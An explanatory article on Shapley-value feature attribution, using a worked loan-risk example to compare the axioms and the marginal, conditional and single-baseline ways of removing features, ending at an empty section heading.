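# Shapley values and grouped feature attribution for explaining machine learning predictions

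## What a feature attribution is

A feature attribution is a number that measures how much one input to a machine learning model contributed to a prediction. The model is a rule, fitted by a computer to past examples, that turns inputs into an output. Each input, such as an income, a pixel or a word, is called a feature. For a very simple model, people can read each feature's role directly from the formula. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that this doesn't work for the most widely used models, neural networks and large collections of decision trees, because they perform too many operations. Attribution methods are meant to recover this information in another way.

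Take a bank whose model estimates the risk that a loan applicant will default, that is, fail to repay. For one applicant the model predicts a risk of 30%. Its average prediction over past applicants is 8%. The model has three features: the applicant's income, debt and number of missed payments. Between them these three values must account for the 22 percentage points that separate this applicant from the average, and an attribution method divides the 22 points among them:

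$$30 = 8 + \phi_{\text{income}} + \phi_{\text{debt}} + \phi_{\text{missed}}$$

Each $\phi$ is an attribution. One possible division gives 15 points to the missed payments, 10 to the debt and −3 to the income. The negative value means that this applicant's income lowered the predicted risk. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) use the term "additive feature attribution method" for any method that explains a prediction as a base value plus one number for each feature.

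The 8% in the equation is the output for the baseline, which is the reference the method compares the prediction with. Here the baseline is the whole set of past applicants. Attributions satisfy completeness when they add up exactly to the difference between the prediction and the baseline output. Many sets of attributions do this. For example, 20, 1 and 1 also add up to 22, and so do 40, −9 and −9. A method therefore needs another rule to choose among them. The most popular rule is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and gives each feature its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added.

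Attribution in this sense is one kind of explanation. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also counts as explanations many things that assign no scores, such as similar past cases or statements of what would have had to differ for the decision to change. It reserves "interpretability" for a property of the model itself, the extent to which a person can predict, audit or modify the model's behaviour from its structure.

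### Four questions about one applicant

People use scores like these to try to answer at least four questions: what the model used, what would change its output, what is true of the world (here, of people who default on loans), and what the applicant should do. The questions sound alike, but one set of scores does not necessarily answer all four.

A model can use a feature even when changing that feature alone would not change the output. Suppose the bank's model outputs "high risk" whenever an applicant has heavy debt or missed payments, and this applicant has both. The model used both facts, but clearing the debt alone would not change the output, and neither would a clean payment record alone. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, illustrated this with the logical expression "1 OR 1". The result is still 1 if either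 value is hidden, so a method that hides one value at a time gives both a score of zero. They called this an incorrect explanation. It is incorrect as an account of what produced the output, but the two zeros are right if the question is what a single change would achieve.

An attribution can describe a model accurately even when the model is wrong about the world. Štrumbelj and Kononenko trained one classifier on data whose features had no connection with the labels. The classifier learned patterns that did not exist, and the attributions showed them. They also explained predictions for a woman who travelled third class on the Titanic. One model put her chance of survival at 67%, against 32% for passengers in general, and her sex accounted for the increase. A neural network gave her a lower chance because third class counted much more heavily against her. Both sets of attributions can be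 accurate, since each describes a different model.

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, separate what a characteristic contributes to an applicant's credit score from the evidence it supplies about default once the lender knows the rest of the record. In their illustration, applicants who match this one on everything else default 10% of the time, and adding this applicant's use of revolving credit (credit cards and similar accounts) raises the figure to 20%. The odds of default rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25, and the evidence is the natural logarithm of that factor, 0.81. If missed payments already show that an applicant is in trouble, heavy card use may add little evidence, even where the model gives it a large share of the score. The 0.81 also does not measure what would happen if the applicant paid the balance down.

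Even a feature's contribution to the score depends on the comparison. Using simulated credit-bureau records, Sudjianto and Burakov compared one applicant, who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the available credit, with two groups of passing applicants under the same model. The delinquency contributed most to the gap in scores when the group was a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed. Revolving credit contributed most when the group had delinquency histories more like this applicant's and used 27% of their credit on average.

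Turning an attribution into advice is harder still. The missed payments may have the largest score in the bank's explanation, but the applicant cannot undo them. An applicant might also lower the predicted risk without lowering the real risk, for example by moving a balance to an account the bank does not see. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that much advice of this kind assumes that changing an input will affect the real outcome, such as a default or a death in intensive care, as well as the model's output. Checking this assumption requires knowing how the data came about, and the paper argues that current attribution methods do not provide that information. *FADO* (2026), a paper on causal explanation for tabular data, likewise distinguishes whether a feature helps predict an outcome from whether intervening on the feature would change the outcome.

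In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) ran two tests that show the conflict numerically. They compared two versions of the Shapley value, which differ in how they fill in features treated as absent. The marginal version draws the absent values independently of the present ones, while the conditional version draws them from their distribution given the present ones.

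The first test used records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and a simple model of default. For each applicant, the team ranked the features by their scores, set up to ten of them in order to the dataset's average, and tracked the predicted odds of default. The odds fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. Conditional scores spread credit over correlated features, including some that the model barely uses or ignores, and changing those features has little or no effect on the output.

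In the second test, the ranking of the two versions reversed. The team took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes plus noise, and trained a model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. The conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes because they gave credit to genes the model had dropped.

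Both models were linear and the drug response was artificial, so the differences may not be the same size in other settings. The mechanism is more general because it requires only correlated features and a model that uses some of them. The LendingClub result also describes the model's output and is not advice, because the features include age, which applicants can't change to the average.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that the game-theoretic set-up does not match the uses people propose for it, and advises against it outside narrow settings where it has a clear interpretation. Chen and colleagues think each version is meaningful for the right application. Their two tests support this milder view for the tasks they chose, but people still have to state the task before choosing the scores.

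### One prediction or many, one feature or several

All the scores so far are local, because each concerns one prediction. A global attribution concerns the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Suppose the bank's model is linear and adds 3 points of risk for every missed payment. That 3 is a global fact about the model. If applicants have one missed payment on average, an applicant with six gets a local attribution of 3 × (6 − 1) = 15 points. An applicant with one gets zero, although the model uses the feature in the same way for both. A local score of zero is therefore poor evidence that a model ignores a feature.

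Complex models have no such coefficient, so analysts often build a global score from local ones. In the leukaemia test, the team ranked genes by the average size of their Shapley values over many samples.

A method can assign either kind of score to a single feature or to a group of features that it adds and removes together. In tabular data, each column is naturally a single feature. But a credit record may list a balance, a credit limit and a utilization rate, which is the balance divided by the limit. Replacing only one of the three would create a record that no applicant could have, so Sudjianto and Burakov treat them as one block.

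In an image, the smallest features are pixels. LIME, a method that fits a simple model to a complex model's behaviour around a single prediction, instead uses patches of neighbouring pixels called superpixels. It keeps or removes each patch as a unit, filling a removed patch with an average of the pixels nearby. In a paragraph, one could similarly score each token (a word or piece of a word that a language model processes as a unit), each word or each sentence.

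A saliency map is an image or text with an attribution shown on each pixel or token, usually as a colour. Stronger colour marks a larger attribution.

In early work on feature attribution, Štrumbelj and Kononenko found that their method could take more than an hour to explain one prediction from a model with 279 features. They noted that an explanation with a hundred or more features would be hard to understand anyway. A photograph has far more pixels than that, which is one practical reason to score groups of features.

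### From Shapley's paper to SHAP

Lloyd Shapley introduced his value in 1953 to assess a player's prospects in a game with several players. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes it as a central concept of cooperative game theory, with applications to economic and political models. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, summed it up as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". In machine learning, the features replace the players and the prediction replaces their joint winnings. A coalition is a subset of the features that the calculation treats as present, with the rest treated as absent.

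Statisticians used the idea before machine learning researchers did, and they applied it to whole models. In *Analysis of regression in game theory approach*, Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001) used the Shapley value to divide credit among correlated predictors in a regression, so that they could compare the predictors' importance. Such correlation distorts the coefficients and can even make a useful predictor appear to contribute negatively to the fit. Chevan and Sutherland had already divided a regression's explained variance in the same way in 1991, but did not recognise the rule as Shapley's.

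Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the Shapley value to single predictions. Their 2009 method retrained the classifier on each subset of the features. Their 2010 paper avoided retraining by averaging the existing classifier's output over substitute values for the absent features, and used random sampling to avoid going through every subset. This made the method usable on any classifier, with access only to its inputs and outputs.

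*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) extended this work and related it to other methods, and SHAP followed in 2017. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods, including LIME, produce explanations of the additive form in the loan equation. They also proved that, for a fixed way of representing absent features, only the Shapley values satisfy three properties they considered desirable, including completeness, which they call local accuracy. They released software as well.

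The proof leaves open how to turn a model into a game, which requires a value function, the rule that gives the model's output for each coalition of features. A 2022 survey by Chen and colleagues compared 24 algorithms, which differ in how they remove features and how they estimate the Shapley values.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, if the class of possible models is moderately rich, methods with completeness and linearity, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at inferring a model's behaviour. The proof establishes that this failure is possible, but how often it happens with the models people use is an empirical question.

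Tests on models provide some of that information. A researcher can build a known right answer into the test, as in the leukaemia test, or use ablation, which means removing the features with high scores and seeing how much the output changes. Both kinds of test measure faithfulness, which is how well the explanation matches what the model does. The results apply only to the models and data tested, and they depend on the measure the researcher chose.

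Faithful scores may still be useless to the person who reads them. The only way to find out is an experiment that measures what people can do with the scores, such as predict the model's next output or catch its mistakes. Lundberg and Lee reported user studies in which their values agreed with human intuition better than those of several other methods. This is a weaker result, because a model may work in a way that nobody would guess.

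Surveys and usage records cover what people do with attributions outside the laboratory and what they think of them. Štrumbelj and Kononenko wrote that oncologists found their explanations very useful, which is evidence of satisfaction but doesn't measure whether any decision improved. Chen and colleagues cite the large number of stars that users have given the SHAP package on GitHub, the code-sharing site, as a sign of its popularity. The count is good evidence that programmers are interested in SHAP, but it doesn't show how many of them read the scores correctly.

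## How the Shapley value divides a prediction

A Shapley value is defined for a game with a set $N$ of $n$ players and a function $v$ that assigns a number to every coalition, or subset of players, with $v(\varnothing)=0$. Chen and colleagues give the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day.

For the loan applicant, the players are the three features. Write A for the income, B for the debt and C for the missed payments. The number $v(S)$ is how many percentage points the model's output lies above the 8% average when only the features in $S$ count as present. Suppose that, for one way of filling in absent features, the values are these:

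| Features present | Predicted risk | $v$ (points above average) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 8% | 0 |
| A | 14% | 6 |
| B | 8% | 0 |
| C | 11% | 3 |
| A, B | 18% | 10 |
| A, C | 17% | 9 |
| B, C | 17% | 9 |
| A, B, C | 30% | 22 |

Debt on its own leaves the prediction at 8%, but removing debt from the full record lowers the prediction by 13 points. Neither way of measuring a feature's contribution gives a workable rule, because the scores don't add up to the 22 points to be divided. The effects of each feature alone add up to 6 + 0 + 3 = 9 points, and the drops from removing each feature from the full record add up to 13 + 13 + 12 = 38 points.

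### An average over orders

Now add the features one at a time. When feature $i$ joins a coalition $S$, its marginal contribution is $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$. In any single order these contributions add up to 22, because each step starts where the previous one ended. But the missed payments contribute 3 points if they come first and 12 if they come last, and nothing about the applicant makes one order the right one. The Shapley value takes the average over all of them:

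$$\phi_i(v)=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Big[v\big(P_i(R)\cup\{i\}\big)-v\big(P_i(R)\big)\Big]$$

Here $R$ runs over the $n!$ possible orders, and $P_i(R)$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in the order $R$. Three features have six orders:

| Order | A (income) | B (debt) | C (missed payments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| B, A, C | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| B, C, A | 13 | 0 | 9 |
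| C, A, B | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| C, B, A | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Average | 9 | 6 | 7 |

The 30% prediction therefore breaks down into 8 + 9 + 6 + 7. With these coalition values, income raises the predicted risk more than either other feature does.

Some of the work in the table is redundant. Income contributes 13 points both after B, C and after C, B, because only the set of earlier features matters and not their sequence. The features in $S$ can come before $i$ in $|S|!$ sequences, and the remaining features can follow in $(n-|S|-1)!$ sequences. Collecting equal terms turns the average over orders into a weighted sum over coalitions:

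$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\Big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\Big]$$

With three features the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each single feature and 1/3 for the pair. For income this gives

$$\phi_A=\tfrac13(6)+\tfrac16(10-0)+\tfrac16(9-3)+\tfrac13(22-9)=9.$$

The saving is trivial here but grows quickly: ten features have 3,628,800 orders and only 1,024 coalitions.

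The weights also define what it means for a feature to join a coalition "formed at random". Each coalition size has the same total weight, so one first draws a size and then a coalition of that size. If all coalitions were equally likely instead, the attributions would be 8.75, 5.75 and 6.75, which add up to 21.25 and leave part of the prediction unexplained.

### Dividends

A second way to reach the same scores shows more of what goes into them. The dividend of a coalition is the part of its value that none of its smaller subsets accounts for:

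$$d(T)=v(T)-\sum_{S\subsetneq T}d(S)$$

The dividend of a single feature is its value, which is 6 for A, 0 for B and 3 for C. Income and debt together are worth 10 and income alone is worth 6, so the pair AB has a dividend of 4. The pair AC is worth 9, the sum of its members' separate values, so its dividend is 0. The pair BC is also worth 9, so its dividend is 9 − 0 − 3 = 6. The dividend for all three features is the total of 22 points minus the dividends above, or 22 − 6 − 3 − 4 − 6 = 3.

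The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the members of its coalition, a form that Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, also uses:

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{d(T)}{|T|}$$

The reason is easy to see from the orders. The dividend of BC appears at the moment when the later of the two features arrives, and that feature collects all 6 points. Over all orders, debt and missed payments each arrive later half of the time, so each averages 3. In a coalition of three, each member completes the coalition in a third of the orders. For the applicant:

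- Income gets 6 + 4/2 + 3/3 = 9.
- Debt gets 4/2 + 6/2 + 3/3 = 6.
- Missed payments get 3 + 6/2 + 3/3 = 7.

So 13 of the 22 points, including all 6 for debt, come from interactions, which are effects that need two or more features together. The final scores don't show this, because a model that just added 9 points for income, 6 for debt and 7 for missed payments would have the same scores. The calculation reduces seven coalition values to three scores, so some information is unavoidably lost.

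Dividends can be negative. In the earlier "debt or missed payments" model, if the output "high risk" counts as 1, each feature alone is worth 1 and both together are also worth 1, so the pair has a dividend of −1. Each feature therefore scores 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, whereas hiding one value at a time gives each a score of zero.

### Four axioms that leave one rule

Averaging over orders sounds fair, but so might other recipes. Shapley argued from the other direction. In his 1953 paper, *A value for n-person games*, he wrote down conditions that a division should meet and showed that only one division meets them. He counted three axioms. Textbooks now often list four, as do Maschler, Solan and Zamir in *The Shapley value*:

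- Completeness (efficiency): the scores add up to $v(N)$, the value of all the features together.
- Symmetry: two features get the same score if they make the same marginal contribution to every coalition that contains neither of them.
- Null player: a feature that contributes nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Additivity: if one game is the sum of two others, so that its value for every coalition is the sum of their values, then each feature's score is the sum of its scores in those two games.

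The proof that these axioms leave only one rule is short once the dividends are available. Osborne and Rubinstein (1994), in *A Course in Game Theory*, start with a simple game $u_T$, which is worth 1 to every coalition containing all of $T$ and 0 to every other. If this game is multiplied by a number $d$, features outside $T$ still contribute nothing, so the null player axiom gives them zero. Features inside $T$ are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal scores. Completeness requires those scores to add up to $d$, so each feature in $T$ gets $d/|T|$.

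Every game is a sum of such simple games, in exactly one way, with the dividends as multipliers. The loan game is

$$v=6u_A+3u_C+4u_{AB}+6u_{BC}+3u_{ABC}.$$

Additivity makes the scores for $v$ the sum of scores that the other axioms have already fixed. This sum is the dividend formula, and no other formula can satisfy all four axioms. It is straightforward to check that the Shapley value satisfies them.

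Every axiom is needed, and Osborne and Rubinstein give counterexamples for three of them. Without symmetry, one could average only over the orders that begin with income, which gives 6, 8.5 and 7.5. Without the null player axiom, one could give every feature 22/3 points, including any that the model never uses. Without additivity, one could give null features zero and divide the total equally among the rest, which again gives 22/3 each for this applicant. The average with equally likely coalitions, which gave a total of 21.25 instead of 22, fails only completeness.

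This applicant's attributions depend heavily on additivity. None of the three features is null and no two of them are interchangeable, so without additivity the other axioms would permit any three numbers that add up to 22.

### Doing without additivity

Young showed that a single condition, which he called strong monotonicity, can replace both additivity and the null player axiom. Under this condition, if a player's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in one game as in another, the player's score must be at least as large too. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies strong monotonicity, symmetry and completeness.

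One consequence of strong monotonicity drives the proof. If a feature makes exactly the same marginal contributions in two games, the condition applies in both directions, so the feature's score must be the same in both. A slightly simplified version of the argument works on the loan numbers:

1. Start with a game that has only the ABC dividend of 3. All three features are interchangeable, so each gets 1.
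2. Add the AB dividend of 4. The marginal contributions of the missed payments stay as they were, so C keeps its 1 point. Income and debt are still interchangeable and share the other 6 points, 3 each.
3. Add the 6 points that income supplies alone. Debt and missed payments keep 3 and 1, and income gets the other 9 of the 13 points now in the game.
4. Add the remaining dividends, 3 for C and 6 for BC. They don't affect income's marginal contributions, so income's score stays at 9.

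Similar steps give 6 for debt and 7 for the missed payments. Young stated his theorem for games in which joining two separate groups never lowers their total value. The "debt or missed payments" model doesn't meet this condition, but the simplified argument works without it.

Osborne and Rubinstein also prove that the Shapley value is the only complete division with "balanced contributions". For any two players, the first loses as much when the second leaves the game as the second loses when the first leaves. If the analyst drops the missed payments from the loan game, income and debt divide 10 points and income's score falls from 9 to 8. Dropping income instead lowers the score of the missed payments from 7 to 6, also a loss of 1. When the players are people, this property has a bargaining interpretation, since someone who threatens to leave faces an equally strong threat in return. Features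 don't bargain, so for a prediction the property is more a neat regularity than a reason to adopt the rule.

### Are these good demands on an explanation?

Shapley assumed that players cooperate and can transfer gains to one another. Percentage points of risk share a unit, so it makes sense to add and divide them. But the features receive nothing, so fairness to them can't be the reason for an axiom. The reason for each axiom must instead be that it makes the explanation more useful or more accurate.

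Completeness ensures that the scores, which add up to 22 here, account for the whole gap between this applicant and the average. But every interaction then has to be included in the scores of single features. Debt gets 6 points, although debt alone adds 0 and removing it from the full record would lower the prediction by 13. With only one feature, completeness alone determines the score, but the score may still mislead. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* gives the example of a model $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$ whose average output is 0. A person with $x=1$ gets an output of 2 and a score of +2, and might conclude that a higher $x$ would raise the output further, although 2 is the maximum.

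Symmetry is open to objection when the list of features is disputable, as it often is. Suppose the bank's file records the debt twice, in dollars and in euros, and either entry gives the model all the information in both. The two entries are interchangeable and get equal scores, but these total 3.83 points, whereas the single entry had 6. Income rises to 9.92 and the missed payments to 8.25, although nothing about the applicant has changed. The same paper points out that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could reach different results for this reason, if one audit counted a sensitive feature and its perfect proxy separately and the other did not.

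In 2019, Frye and colleagues proposed giving up symmetry by averaging only over orders in which known causes enter before their effects. An analyst who believes that income influences both debt and missed payments could then use the scores 6, 8.5 and 7.5 from the orders that begin with income. With these scores, the analyst can answer a more specific question than with the Shapley value, but the answer is only as good as the analyst's beliefs about the causes.

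The null player axiom is probably the easiest to accept, since a feature that changes nothing should not get credit. However, a feature that gets zero credit can still affect the prediction. Suppose income adds 2 points on its own and subtracts 2 when debt is present. Its average contribution is zero, although it changes the prediction in both cases. Whether a feature "changes nothing" also depends on how the analyst represents absent features, which is why the conditional scores could credit genes that the leukaemia model had dropped.

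Additivity is natural for payments. If a company profits from two contracts, an employee's total pay shouldn't depend on whether the accountant divides the profits separately or together. Even for games between people, though, Osborne and Rubinstein call the axiom "mathematically convenient but hard to motivate", because people may play a combined game differently from its parts. They quote Luce and Raiffa, who in 1957 saw this as a flaw in the Shapley value itself.

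That worry doesn't apply to features, which don't act, and neither does the payroll argument. The axiom still has a good justification in one common case, when the model is a sum. A boosted tree model adds up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, and it's reasonable to want a feature's score for the whole model to equal the sum of its scores for the trees. For a model without such parts, the two games in the axiom may not correspond to anything that anyone wants explained.

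*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations* partly defends additivity before criticising it. Without the axiom, one could split the total equally among all features that aren't null. In a linear model with independent features, a feature with a huge effect would then get the same score as one with a tiny effect. This defence is weak because Osborne and Rubinstein use a broader version of the null player axiom, which gives a player who contributes the same amount to every coalition that amount. Every feature of such a linear model contributes in this way, so the sensible scores follow without additivity. Additivity matters for models with interactions, where it's harder to say what the right scores would be.

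The paper's criticism uses a model that multiplies its features together, where the features are independent and average zero. With two features whose values are 10 and 0.1, the output is 1. If either is absent, the average output is 0, so each gets a score of 1/2. Yet adding 0.1 to the smaller feature would double the output, while adding 0.1 to the larger one would raise it only to 1.01, so the equal scores are a poor guide to which change would matter more. The two features are interchangeable in this game, so symmetry and completeness alone force the equal split. Additivity is therefore not responsible, and replacing it with Young's condition would change nothing. The problem lies in the game, which includes the average output when a feature is absent but not the effect of a small change in its value.

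Strong monotonicity is easier to defend than additivity as a requirement for explanations. If the bank updates its model so that missed payments add at least as much risk as before when combined with any set of other features, the attribution to missed payments shouldn't decrease. Only the Shapley value satisfies strong monotonicity, symmetry and completeness, so accepting these three conditions also means accepting additivity.

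A method for explaining a single prediction doesn't have to obey axioms about every conceivable game. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, proved that it's enough to apply the axioms to games built by adding and subtracting subgames of the game in question. A subgame is the game that remains when only some of the players count. This requirement is much weaker, but a reader who sees no sense in adding games together will still object to it.

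### Unique only for a given game

All of these theorems, and the uniqueness proof for SHAP, take the function $v$ as given. Suppose another way of filling in absent features gave debt alone a value of 6 instead of 0, perhaps because applicants with heavy debt tend to have missed payments too. With the rest of the table unchanged, the Shapley values become 8 for income, 8 for debt and 6 for missed payments. Both these values and the original 9, 6 and 7 satisfy every axiom, so the axioms cannot be used to choose between the two tables.

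The choice of output to explain matters as much as the treatment of absent features. Suppose the bank rejects anyone whose predicted risk is above 17.5%, and the applicant asks why they were rejected. A coalition is now worth 1 if its predicted risk in the original table is above 17.5%, and 0 otherwise. Only income with debt (18%) and the full record (30%) exceed the threshold. Income and debt therefore get 1/2 each, and missed payments get zero, although they accounted for 7 of the 22 points when the output was the predicted risk.

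## What it means to remove a feature

Debt alone was worth 0 points in one of the two loan tables and 6 in the other. The bank's model can't show which is right, because it has no output for "debt alone". *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) points out that most models need a value for every feature before they can make a prediction. If the software reads an empty income field as zero, the model makes a prediction for somebody with no income rather than for somebody whose income is unknown.

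One way to remove a feature is to retrain the model without it, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko did in 2009. But this requires training a new model for every coalition, and the scores then describe all of those models, not just the one the bank uses. The alternative is to keep the model and substitute other values for the absent features.

### Three replacement rules

Let $x_S$ be the applicant's values for the features in coalition $S$, $\bar S$ the remaining features, and $X$ the record of a randomly drawn past applicant. Three rules for the output $f_S(x)$ are common.

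The single-baseline rule takes the absent values from one fixed reference record $b$:

$$f_S(x)=f(x_S,\,b_{\bar S})$$

The marginal rule averages over absent values drawn without regard to the present ones:

$$f_S(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})\big]$$

The conditional rule averages only over absent values that occur together with the present ones:

$$f_S(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S\big]$$

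In each case the value function is $v(S)=f_S(x)-f_\varnothing(x)$, the change from the output with nothing present.

Suppose debt is the only feature present. With a single baseline, the analyst combines this applicant's debt with the income and payment record of one reference applicant. Under the marginal rule, the analyst borrows the income and payment record of every past applicant in turn and averages the predictions. Under the conditional rule, the analyst does the same but uses only past applicants with a similar debt, whose worse payment records could make debt alone worth 6 points instead of 0.

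The marginal and conditional rules both start from the average prediction of 8%, so they divide the same 22 points. A single baseline starts from the reference applicant's prediction. If that is 5%, there are 25 points to divide.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe the marginal rule as a single baseline drawn at random. Because Shapley values are additive, each feature's marginal score is the average of its scores with each past applicant as the baseline.

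### A model that ignores one of its features

The smallest useful example has two features and a model that reads only one of them, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$. Let both features follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), with correlation $r$ between them. Someone who knows only $x_2$ should then expect $x_1$ to be $r\,x_2$. The coalition values are:

| Features present | Marginal $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
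|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |
| $x_2$ | 0 | $r\,x_2$ |
| both | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |

Under the marginal rule $x_2$ adds nothing in either order, so it gets zero and $x_1$ gets the whole output. Under the conditional rule $x_2$ adds $r\,x_2$ when it comes first and nothing when it comes second:

$$\phi_2=\tfrac12(r\,x_2-0)+\tfrac12(x_1-x_1)=\frac{r\,x_2}{2},\qquad \phi_1=x_1-\frac{r\,x_2}{2}$$

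The model outputs $x_1$ and does not use $x_2$, but with $r=0.8$, $x_1=1$ and $x_2=2$, the conditional scores are 0.2 for $x_1$ and 0.8 for $x_2$.

This doesn't violate any of Shapley's axioms. The null player axiom applies to the game, and $x_2$ is not a null player in the conditional game because learning its value changes the expected output. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore state a separate axiom about the model, called Dummy, which requires that a feature get zero attribution if it never affects $f$, whatever values the other features take. The single-baseline and marginal rules satisfy Dummy, but the conditional rule doesn't.

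The marginal scores show which features the model used, which is one of the four questions about the loan applicant. Here the model used only $x_1$. The scores also correctly show that changing $x_2$ alone would not change the output. In a model with interactions, they are a rougher guide to what would change the output, because each score averages over many different changes.

The conditional scores measure how much an observer learns about the output from each value, which depends on how the features vary together in the data. They don't answer either of these questions. They come closer to describing the world, but they capture only associations, and only as far as the model is accurate. An applicant can't tell from either set of scores what to do, because the correlation would be 0.8 whether $x_2$ causes $x_1$ or both have a common cause. Raising $x_2$ in real life would raise the prediction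 only in the first case.

### Setting a value and observing it

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule. Because conditional averages are hard to compute, their software approximated them by drawing the absent features independently of the present ones, which amounts to the marginal rule. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that SHAP should have been defined with the marginal rule, which the software already used. They wrote the paper partly to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP by estimating conditional averages more accurately.

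Their argument rests on a distinction between the applicant's real income and the number in the income field. In the world, income, debt and missed payments may affect one another in ways nobody knows. Inside the computer the situation is simple, because the numbers in the fields cause the output and nothing else does. To find out what one field contributes, one sets it by hand and leaves the other fields alone. Causal theory writes such an intervention with Judea Pearl's *do* operator, and for the fields of a program it gives

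$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})\big],$$

where $Y$ is the program's output. The right-hand side is the marginal rule. Typing a high debt into the form doesn't alter the payment record in the next field, whereas *observing* a high debt gives a reason to expect a worse payment record. The conditional average mixes the effect of the debt field with that expectation. The argument also needs no causal knowledge about borrowers, which is a large practical advantage.

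Janzing and colleagues also ran numerical tests on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone motion data. They took $\alpha_j(x_j-\mathbb{E}[X_j])$ as the correct score for feature $j$, where $\alpha_j$ is its coefficient, and found that the conditional scores were much further from it than the marginal scores. But the marginal rule gives exactly this formula for a linear model, so the tests can't establish which rule is correct, only how far apart the two can be on realistic data.

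### Records that nobody could have

The marginal rule has a cost, which is that it builds impossible records. It may combine one applicant's very low income with another's very large mortgage. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, show the same thing with an image of a handwritten digit. When the calculation keeps some of the pixels and takes the rest from other digits, the result is a jumble that no one would write. A model has never seen such inputs in training, so its output for them may be arbitrary, yet those outputs enter the average. (The "data manifold" of the title is the set of inputs that could really occur.)

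They tested how much this matters with 10,000 artificial records of 20 features each. In 99% of the records, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features followed the opposite value. A standard outlier detector identified these outliers perfectly, and the correct explanation was known to be that the first five features didn't fit with the rest. They counted an explanation as wrong if those five features didn't get the five largest scores. Marginal scores were wrong for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional scores were wrong far less often.

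The errors arose because mixing a record whose hidden value is 0 with one whose hidden value is 1 produces an outlier, which the detector correctly flags. The marginal calculation therefore compared the real outlier with outliers created by the mixing. The test favours the conditional rule in one respect, because the team knew the exact distribution of the data and could draw the absent values from it. With real data, they would have had to estimate that distribution.

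In their other main example, Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex, a sensitive feature. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of the data. Its marginal score for sex, averaged over the dataset, was zero, but its conditional scores stayed close to those of the original network. Other features can act as proxies for sex, so a model can stop using sex as an input and still treat men and women almost as it did before.

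Sundararajan and Najmi use a fairness audit to make the opposite point. If the rules forbid a model from using a feature and the model doesn't use it, the feature's conditional score may still be large, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that the model is sensitive to it. Each example is sound for the kind of audit it describes. In both cases, the score should be zero if the auditor wants to know whether the model uses the field, but not if the auditor wants to know whether its predictions carry information about sex.

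Chen and colleagues, who ran the LendingClub and leukaemia tests, found a similar result in a US health survey of 25,535 people. They predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. Body mass index still received conditional credit when they added it to the features to explain. They suggest that such scores could reveal a model's indirect reliance on a sensitive feature, though they concede that a simple correlation analysis would also find the features that stand in for it.

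### How many Shapley values are there?

Researchers have published many methods under Shapley's name, with different value functions and different results. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that this makes the usual appeal to uniqueness meaningless. The conditional rule alone has many versions, because nobody knows the true distribution of the data and different ways of estimating it give different scores.

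The most obvious estimate averages the model's predictions over the past records that match the present features exactly. This fails with continuous measurements. If no one else in the data shares any of a person's exact values, then any single present feature matches only that person's own record, and every coalition except the empty one has the same value. The first feature added gets all the credit, so averaging over the orders gives all features equal scores, whatever the model.

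Sundararajan and Najmi examined the problem using data on 442 diabetes patients, with ten features per patient. Their linear model used only three of the features, but conditional scores computed from exact matches also gave credit to the other seven. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would make all ten scores identical. Counting near matches as matches helps, but the scores then depend on how near a match has to be, and they found no clear way to set that limit.

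They recommend the single baseline and prove a uniqueness theorem for it, using axioms about the model rather than the game. Using a single baseline removes the estimation problem, but someone still has to choose the baseline record.

### The dilemma and the replies

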